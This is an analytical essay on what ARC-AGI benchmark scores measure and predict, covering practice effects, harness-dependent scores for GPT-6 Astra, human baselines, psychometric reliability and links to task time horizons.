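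Gemini 3.1 Pro's ARC scores were unexpectedly high for its ECI. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 but scored 45% to Claude's 64% on the new puzzles, which nobody could have practised. If Gemini's advantage had come from being better at finding rules, it should have carried over to these. Practice with ARC would explain why it didn't. But the comparison is flawed, because there were only 50 new puzzles and Claude used about twice as many tokens on them as Gemini did.

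These findings concern different sets of puzzles, and most of them don't touch the official scores directly:

| Evidence | Version and task set |
|---|---|
| Correct grids from unintended rules | ConceptARC, which isn't part of the official series |
| Programs that fail on fresh examples | ARC-AGI-1 public training set and 50 new puzzles |
| Lower scores with symbols than with digits | Public evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 |
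| Training on ARC puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 public training set |
| ARC's colours in a model's reasoning | ARC Prize's tests of Gemini 3 Deep Think on grid puzzles |
| About 10,000 scores given to competition entrants | ARC-AGI-1 private set |

Only the last row is about a secret set, and what it describes affects the competition programs more than the commercial models, which ARC Prize tests on different puzzles. The worry with commercial models is that they have been trained on so many similar puzzles that even a secret one is not new to them. Nothing here shows that a company has seen the secret puzzles.

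### What the games add

The foundation responded by making the secret tasks different in kind from the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 has no training set, and its secret games use mechanics that the public games mostly lack. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They judged two games too alike if a single program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

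ARC-AGI-3 also asks for more than the grid puzzles did. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four components:

- **Exploration:** getting information by acting, since the game doesn't volunteer any.
- **Modelling:** turning what happens on the screen into a general picture of how the game works, so that the player can predict what a move will do.
- **Goal-setting:** working out what is worth aiming for without instructions.
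- **Planning and execution:** choosing a series of moves towards the goal and changing course when something unexpected happens.

The grid puzzles tested mainly the second of these four abilities. The games produce a single score, though, so we can't tell from a low score which ability was missing. A player may get zero because it never discovers what a switch does, or because it discovers this but can't plan a route.

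The games are harder to pass than grid puzzles with a rule that merely happens to fit. A grid puzzle requires applying a rule only once or twice, while a player has to use what it has learned for dozens of moves over several levels, so a false picture of the game soon leads to wasted moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays together with the models' reasoning. Both models scored below 0.5%. One common failure was "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model identified what a move did but not how the game as a whole worked. On a grid puzzle, such a half-right idea might sometimes have been enough for a correct answer.

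Four months later, GPT-6 Astra behaved quite differently. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics down as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. This account relies on the model's own reasoning, and the ConceptARC results suggest that a stated rule may not be the one in use. But Astra's moves support the account, because it would be hard to complete levels in so few moves with a false picture of the game. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that in one run Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average.

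The foundation still doesn't treat this as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small, closed worlds in which the same move always has the same effect. A company could also build thousands of lookalike games and train a model on them. Keeping the real games secret doesn't prevent this, just as keeping the puzzles secret didn't. The foundation wants to discount scores obtained this way and refuses to rank systems built for the games, but it can't inspect what a commercial model was trained on.

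### How a harness changes the score

A score on the games depends on both the model and its harness. Astra's 96%, for example, comes from a run with OpenAI's memory features. Some harnesses have a lot of human thinking built in. The foundation released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying people's moves.

A less extreme example comes from a test of Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then ran these harnesses on all the others. A harness from Duke University raised Opus's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but left it at 0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize compares the entry that won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize in June to the Duke harness. It explains that the entry turns the state of the game into Python variables, so that the model can treat the game as an interactive coding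 problem.

The foundation concludes that hand-made harnesses do well on games their builders have seen and don't carry over to others, and press coverage likewise called TR87 familiar. But the foundation names only LS20, FT09 and VC33 as the games the builders worked from. If the builders hadn't seen TR87, their harness carried over to one new game and failed on another, which only partly fits the foundation's conclusion. Either way, the TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and play at least one game well with help, so its score of 0.5% on the secret games didn't come simply from an inability to read the screen.

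ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, neither of which contains strategies for particular games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The scores below are from ARC Prize, except the last, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports.

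| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | – | 96.7% |

More reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter, unlike with the Standard harness. Astra scored higher with the adapter and reasoning switched off (96.7%) than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Remembering what had happened evidently mattered more than thinking for longer. The 96.7% is a little puzzling if the adapter helps by preserving reasoning, because a model with reasoning off should have little to preserve. The benefit may come mostly from keeping the history of the game.

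The better results also cost less, because a model that retains more information needs fewer moves and repeats less reasoning. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

### Which figure belongs to the model?

OpenAI advertised the 99.9% score. Its *GPT-6 Astra* describes the benchmark as saturated and quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that Astra nearly matches people on this test. TNW argues that OpenAI is selling a model, but that the 99.9% came from a system built around one. The same article quotes Mike Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

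Astra's 62.7% is the right score for comparing it with other models. Many reports, including TNW's first, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score, like Astra's 62.7%, came from the Standard harness. Sol also does much better with OpenAI's own harness, which makes the usual comparison even more misleading.

But the 99.9% score seems to be the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. If a chess player forgot all her thoughts after each move and kept only what she had written on a note card, her results would depend partly on how well she wrote notes. The people who set the human baseline could remember everything they had seen, so a harness that lets a model do the same makes the comparison fairer.

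The foundation's principles don't rule out the adapter. In April it wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that future AGI systems "will not need task-specific external handholding", but the adapter isn't specific to any task and uses documented features that any developer can call. The foundation also wrote that it expected good general ideas to move from outside harnesses into the models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and was later built into o1. Memory may be moving into the models too, in which case the distinction between the two figures would no longer matter much.

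The higher figure has another problem besides comparability. Outsiders can't read exactly what reasoning the adapter preserves from one move to the next, so it is harder to check the account of symbolic models and logical rules in the runs where Astra did best.

### The three views after these findings

Recent high scores on the grid puzzles are the main problem for the view that ARC measures fluid intelligence. Chollet designed ARC so that practice wouldn't raise scores, but his own foundation now says it has. A model that scores 95% on ARC-AGI-1 may have worked out most of the rules during the test, or it may have practised on near-copies of them beforehand, and Chollet counts only the first as intelligence. This doesn't affect the evidence from early language models' low scores, since practice can't explain failure. The games are now his best evidence. Astra's small number of moves is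 what we would expect from a system that learns efficiently, unless OpenAI trained it on a great many similar games.

People who hold the single-capability view can point out that on nearly every benchmark, models get some answers right for poor reasons or because they were trained on similar questions. ARC was meant to avoid these problems. If it has them too, there is less reason to think it measures something other benchmarks miss. Training on similar questions would even help ARC scores follow general capability, as long as the companies with the best models also did the most of it.

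But the results on the new puzzles don't fit this view well. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have ECIs within two points of one another, yet they got 31%, 64% and 45% of the grids right, respectively. GPT-5.4 did worst despite having the highest ECI of the three. Even where ARC-AGI-1 scores rise fastest with ECI, a two-point difference in ECI corresponds to a difference of only about 10 percentage points in score.

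That gap is some evidence for the separate-ability view, but these experiments also suggest that an ARC score depends on several abilities. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 found the intended rule equally often but differed by 21 points in accuracy. Astra gained 37 points from better memory. Models that could state a rule from a picture couldn't draw the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues list induction, visual processing and memory as different abilities, and all of them affect the score. Grading the rules that models state would isolate induction better than grading the grids they produce.

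It is also unclear whether the gap on the new puzzles reflects an ability at all. The three models ran at low effort, and Claude used about twice as many tokens as the other two. If the gap remained with equal token budgets and a few hundred puzzles instead of 50, neither general capability nor practice on ARC's public puzzles could easily explain it.

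## What do ARC scores predict, in people and in machines?

An ARC score could still help predict what else a solver can do, however the solver finds its answers. Chollet wrote in 2019 that an intelligence benchmark should have a measured statistical link to success on "a range of real-world tasks".

### How well people do on the puzzles

On the 2024 podcast, Chollet said average people scored 85% on ARC. According to the listener's notes in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, these people worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and Patel doubted they were average.

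*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of the same kind of workers, found lower scores. It tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Most people got five random puzzles, with three tries at each. Participants solved 76% of the training puzzles and 64% of the evaluation puzzles, or 73% and 60% with two tries, which is what AI systems get. An earlier estimate of 84% came from only 40 puzzles, all from the easier training set.

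These averages are somewhat uncertain. About a quarter of the people given evaluation puzzles quit before finishing, and depending on how they would have done, the 64% could be anywhere from 56% to 69%. LeGris and colleagues also note that better pay or different participants might have changed the result. Still, at least one person solved each of 790 puzzles, although only about ten people tried each one.

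ARC Prize tested people in person for the later versions:

| Version | People tested | Average result | Which tasks the designers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public training | 783 | 73% in two tries | All 400 |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 946 | 60% in two tries | All 400 |
| ARC-AGI-2, evaluation sets | 407, including tests of rejected tasks | 66% of test outputs | Those that at least two people solved |
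| ARC-AGI-3 | About 500, ten per game | Varies by game | Those that at least two people finished |

The 66% human score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't mean that people find it easier than the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, because the ARC-AGI-2 testers were paid much more. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each correct task, while the online workers who took ARC-AGI-1 got $10 and a possible $1 bonus. Selecting tasks that people could solve had a smaller effect on the score. Chollet and colleagues report that testers solved 62% of everything they attempted, including the rejected tasks.

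The filter for the ARC-AGI-3 games is quite lenient. Say only one person in five can finish a certain game. The chance that at least two of ten testers finish it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 62%

A game that most people fail would usually pass the benchmark's screening. The human baseline for a level also counts only the people who finished it, so if four of ten people finish, the baseline is the third-best result of the ten. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and on the harder levels that meant beating better-than-average players.

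### What a person's score tells you

ARC scores can predict something about a person only if some people consistently do better than others, and the online study suggests they do. If everyone were equally good at ARC, the chance of solving all of five random training puzzles would be 0.762⁵, or 26%, and almost nobody would solve none. But 40% of people solved all their puzzles and 8.6% solved none. People who quit early or didn't try inflate both figures, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference from what equal ability would produce.

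Five puzzles is still a very short test. By a rough calculation that isn't in the study, the 40% figure implies that a person's results on any two puzzles correlate at about 0.2. The usual formula then gives the reliability of a five-puzzle score, meaning the share of its variance that isn't error:

5 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.56

If people's true ARC ability correlated at 0.7 with an error-free intelligence test, the correlation measured with these scores would be only 0.7 × √0.56 = 0.52. A study of how ARC relates to intelligence would need to give each person many more puzzles.

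Chollet hoped in 2019 to compare people's ARC scores with the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. LeGris and colleagues report no intelligence-test scores, so their data don't allow this comparison. The people who attempted the ARC-AGI-2 tasks filled in a survey about their jobs, their experience of programming and maths, and how good they were at puzzles. None of their answers were clearly related to their scores. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks require general problem-solving rather than specialised knowledge.

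That reading is a little generous. In most populations, intelligence goes along with schooling and occupation, so scores on a good test of general intelligence should correlate at least somewhat with people's background in maths, while scores on a test of a narrow puzzle skill could easily show no correlation. Noise in the ARC scores is a less likely explanation here, since each person attempted about 33 test outputs on average. But people judge their own abilities poorly, so the survey is weak evidence either way.

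Raven's matrices, which Chollet describes as similar to ARC in format, have been studied for much longer than ARC. In 2015, the psychologist Gilles Gignac analysed three large samples of people and estimated that the general factor explained about 50% of the variance in Raven's scores. Another 10% or so came from fluid reasoning apart from the general factor, about 25% was reliable but specific to the test, and the remaining 15% or so was error.

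If ARC works like Raven's in people, it would have a loading of about 0.7 on the general factor. It would then be a decent test of general intelligence, though a sizeable part of the score would be specific to its puzzles. ARC might do better than Raven's, because its puzzles are more varied and the solver has to build the answer instead of picking it from a list. But Chollet and colleagues say that people at the upper end of the intelligence range could solve over 97% of ARC-AGI-1 without much effort, so it can't distinguish between those people.

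### Why the same score can mean different things

Even if a good study found that ARC predicts general intelligence in people, we would also need measurement invariance to apply this to machines. A test is invariant if test-takers with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. A maths exam in English isn't invariant between English and French pupils, because a French pupil who is just as good at maths will score lower.

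If people and machines make different kinds of mistakes on ARC, their scores may not measure the same ability. LeGris and colleagues compared people with a 2024 system that had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs and then chose the answer by vote. The grid dimensions were wrong in 8% of the system's wrong answers and in more than a quarter of people's. Among wrong answers of the right size, people and the system were equally far from the correct grid, but they tended to get different cells wrong. People also gained more from a second try, which raised their accuracy on the evaluation puzzles from 48% to 60%, compared with 38.5% to 42% for the system.

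This suggests that people and that system solved the puzzles in different ways, as LeGris and colleagues conclude, but it doesn't prove that the test is unfair. In later ConceptARC experiments by Beger and colleagues, o3 matched people's accuracy but relied on unintended rules more often, which also suggests a difference in method.

The specialised networks are a starker example. Cognizant's 75-million-parameter model reportedly scored about 76% on the public evaluation puzzles, where people averaged 60%. You might reasonably expect a person who scored 76% to be good at other reasoning too, but not the network, because it can only fill in grids.

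Chollet replies that a comparison is fair if both sides start with similar knowledge. In his 2019 paper, he asks for the same range of tasks, a fixed level of skill that both sides can reach, and similar priors. He applied similar thinking to the harness dispute in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use.

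These rules make it fairer to compare the scores of people and machines, but the same score can still predict different things in each. A pocket calculator and a person can multiply two eight-digit numbers using the same rules of arithmetic and no outside knowledge. A person who did it in their head in a second would probably be good at other mental work, but the calculator wouldn't be. Controlling for priors removes one reason for such differences, but a model that does well on ARC may still lack the other abilities that accompany a high score in people.

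*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collected people's accounts of what they were thinking as they played ARC-AGI-3. Researchers could compare these accounts with models' public game records. If people and models discovered the games' mechanics in a similar order and got stuck in the same places, we would have more reason to think the score means the same thing for both.

### What the models that solved ARC can do

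The more direct test is to look at the solvers. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks the grid puzzles have shown good "predictive power". *ARC-AGI-3* says that in late 2024 ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to identify precisely when leading models acquired fluid reasoning. It adds that progress on ARC-AGI-2 confirmed the trend, and that the same reasoning ability made coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex a commercial success.

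The foundation says that models without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. So ARC separated reasoning models from other models unusually sharply, and the reasoning models turned out to be much more useful for programming. But this is a single event, and the foundation described it afterwards. Scores on other benchmarks were also rising fast at the time, so people might have predicted the success of coding tools without ARC.

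The foundation's own account also counts against Chollet's 2019 prediction that a system able to solve ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* says that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model already knows it well and exact feedback on the answers is available, such as whether a program passes its tests. *ARC Prize 2025* describes these models' reasoning as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage".

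*ARC-AGI-3* claims that people's reasoning, by contrast, isn't limited by what they know about a subject. That seems overstated, since someone who has never studied chemistry can't reason far about it either. But if the foundation is roughly right about the models, they solved the grid puzzles without gaining the breadth that Chollet predicted.

Chollet can answer that practice on similar puzzles spoiled the test. He may be right, but a model's score would still be a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere, because outsiders can't tell how much the model has practised.

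A low score can mislead too. GPT-5.6 Sol solved an old open problem in mathematics but did badly at simple computer games with the official harness, a combination that would be very surprising in a person.

### Predicting how long a task a model can finish

Time horizons come closer to measuring usefulness than most benchmark scores do, although no single number measures it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

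Ho and colleagues tested how well benchmark scores predict this. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known time horizons, then used it to predict the other 40%. Epoch's combined score, the basis of the ECI, gave an R² of 0.85, which means that it accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their equation is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

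where C is the combined score on the paper's original scale. GPT-4o has a C of 1.77, which gives 7 minutes. GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives about three hours.

Single benchmarks generally did worse. Only 18 of the 38 had at least five models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. The R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond and 0.97 for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, but the FrontierMath figure came from only about ten models. For SWE-bench Verified the R² was negative, which means its predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average. That is strange for a test of software skills, and it suggests that these figures reflect the small samples as much as the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues don't mention ARC when discussing these results.

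A figure for ARC alone wouldn't settle much anyway. Almost any benchmark predicts time horizons to some extent, because better models do better at both. What matters here is whether ARC improves a prediction that already uses the combined score. To find out, researchers could recalculate the ECI without ARC and see whether adding the ARC score raises R². The gain depends on three correlations:

```
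gain in R² = (a − e × b)² / (1 − b²)

a = correlation of ARC with the log time horizon
e = correlation of the ECI with the log time horizon
b = correlation of ARC with the ECI
```

Taking the square root of 0.85 gives e = 0.922. For b, the nine models compared earlier gave 0.77 between ARC-AGI-2 and the ECI. If ARC relates to the ECI in this way and otherwise predicts time horizons as well as the median benchmark, a is the square root of 0.62, or 0.787. Then

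gain = (0.787 − 0.922 × 0.77)² ÷ (1 − 0.77²) = 0.015

R² would rise from 0.85 to about 0.865, which hardly matters in practice. Detecting a gain that small would take around 70 models, while Ho and colleagues had about 26. For R² to reach 0.90, ARC would need an R² of about 0.73 by itself, close to that of GPQA Diamond. So ARC could add something useful only if the part of it that differs from general capability also matters for long tasks, and it won't help if that part is skill with coloured grids.

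The games seem the best candidate, since a task that takes hours also requires exploring, planning and remembering what happened. But until July 2026 nearly all official scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 2%, so there are still few models to test the idea on.

### What happened to forecasts based on ARC

People already use ARC to forecast the future of AI, without waiting for such studies. When Chollet spoke of a plateau in June 2024, Knoop added that the longer ARC went unbeaten, the more plausible it looked that progress in language models had stalled. Patel kept asking why the next year's best model wouldn't simply master the test. Chollet was sceptical but agreed that the question was empirical.

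The answer came six months later with the o3 preview. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's reaction: "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." The Decoder later reported his explanation that making models bigger had indeed stopped helping. He credits the progress since 2024 to test-time adaptation, in which a system adapts to a new problem while working on it.

Chollet can fairly argue that the narrow version of his forecast held up, since bigger models without this ability still do badly on ARC-AGI-1. But the plateau in scores proved a poor guide to AI progress within months, because it showed only that one method was failing at ARC, not how soon somebody would find another.

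In the forum argument of April 2025, one side cited models' scores of about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 as a reason to expect no AGI by 2030. But Chollet and colleagues say that scores below 5% on this test generally aren't meaningful, because lucky pattern-matching can produce them. A 3% score therefore showed that models couldn't yet do the puzzles, but it didn't show how far they were from doing them. Similarly, Ho and colleagues say their method tends to overestimate how hard a new benchmark is when nearly all the scores on it are close to zero.

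One critic in that argument suggested that scores might jump within a generation or two of models, and the best score passed 75% within a year. The forecast runs until 2030 and could still be right for other reasons, but ARC-AGI-2 no longer supports it. The forecaster had said that failing the test shows a system isn't AGI, while passing would show only a step forward. That is reasonable as a definition, but in forecasting, anyone who thinks a low score makes AGI soon less likely must also accept that a high score makes it at least slightly more likely.

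The forecasts about ARC-AGI-3 went in the other direction. In April 2026, Semafor reported the foundation's claim that the test would warn when true AGI arrived. Fast Company's article on the launch, *This new benchmark could expose AI's biggest weakness* (2026), said that a high score "could also serve as evidence" of AGI. Semafor reported a more cautious claim from Chollet himself, that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

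Five months later, Astra got nearly full marks with OpenAI's memory features. If such a score on ARC-AGI-3 were a sign of AGI, Astra would count as AGI. But the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and that it had said at the launch that mastering the games wouldn't prove AGI. It stands by the more cautious claim, and describes Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation.

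The foundation has also admitted that one of its predictions failed. Before the launch, its researchers expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could finish. ARC Prize now reports that results are closer to all or nothing. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

It is harder to judge how much warning the games gave. Astra doubled the previous record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but on the ECI it was only about 1.7 points above the trend for its release date. The trend rises 14 points a year, so Astra was about six weeks ahead of it, although its score and the trend come from different editions of the index. If Astra turns out to be far better than earlier models at learning unfamiliar work, ARC was the better guide.
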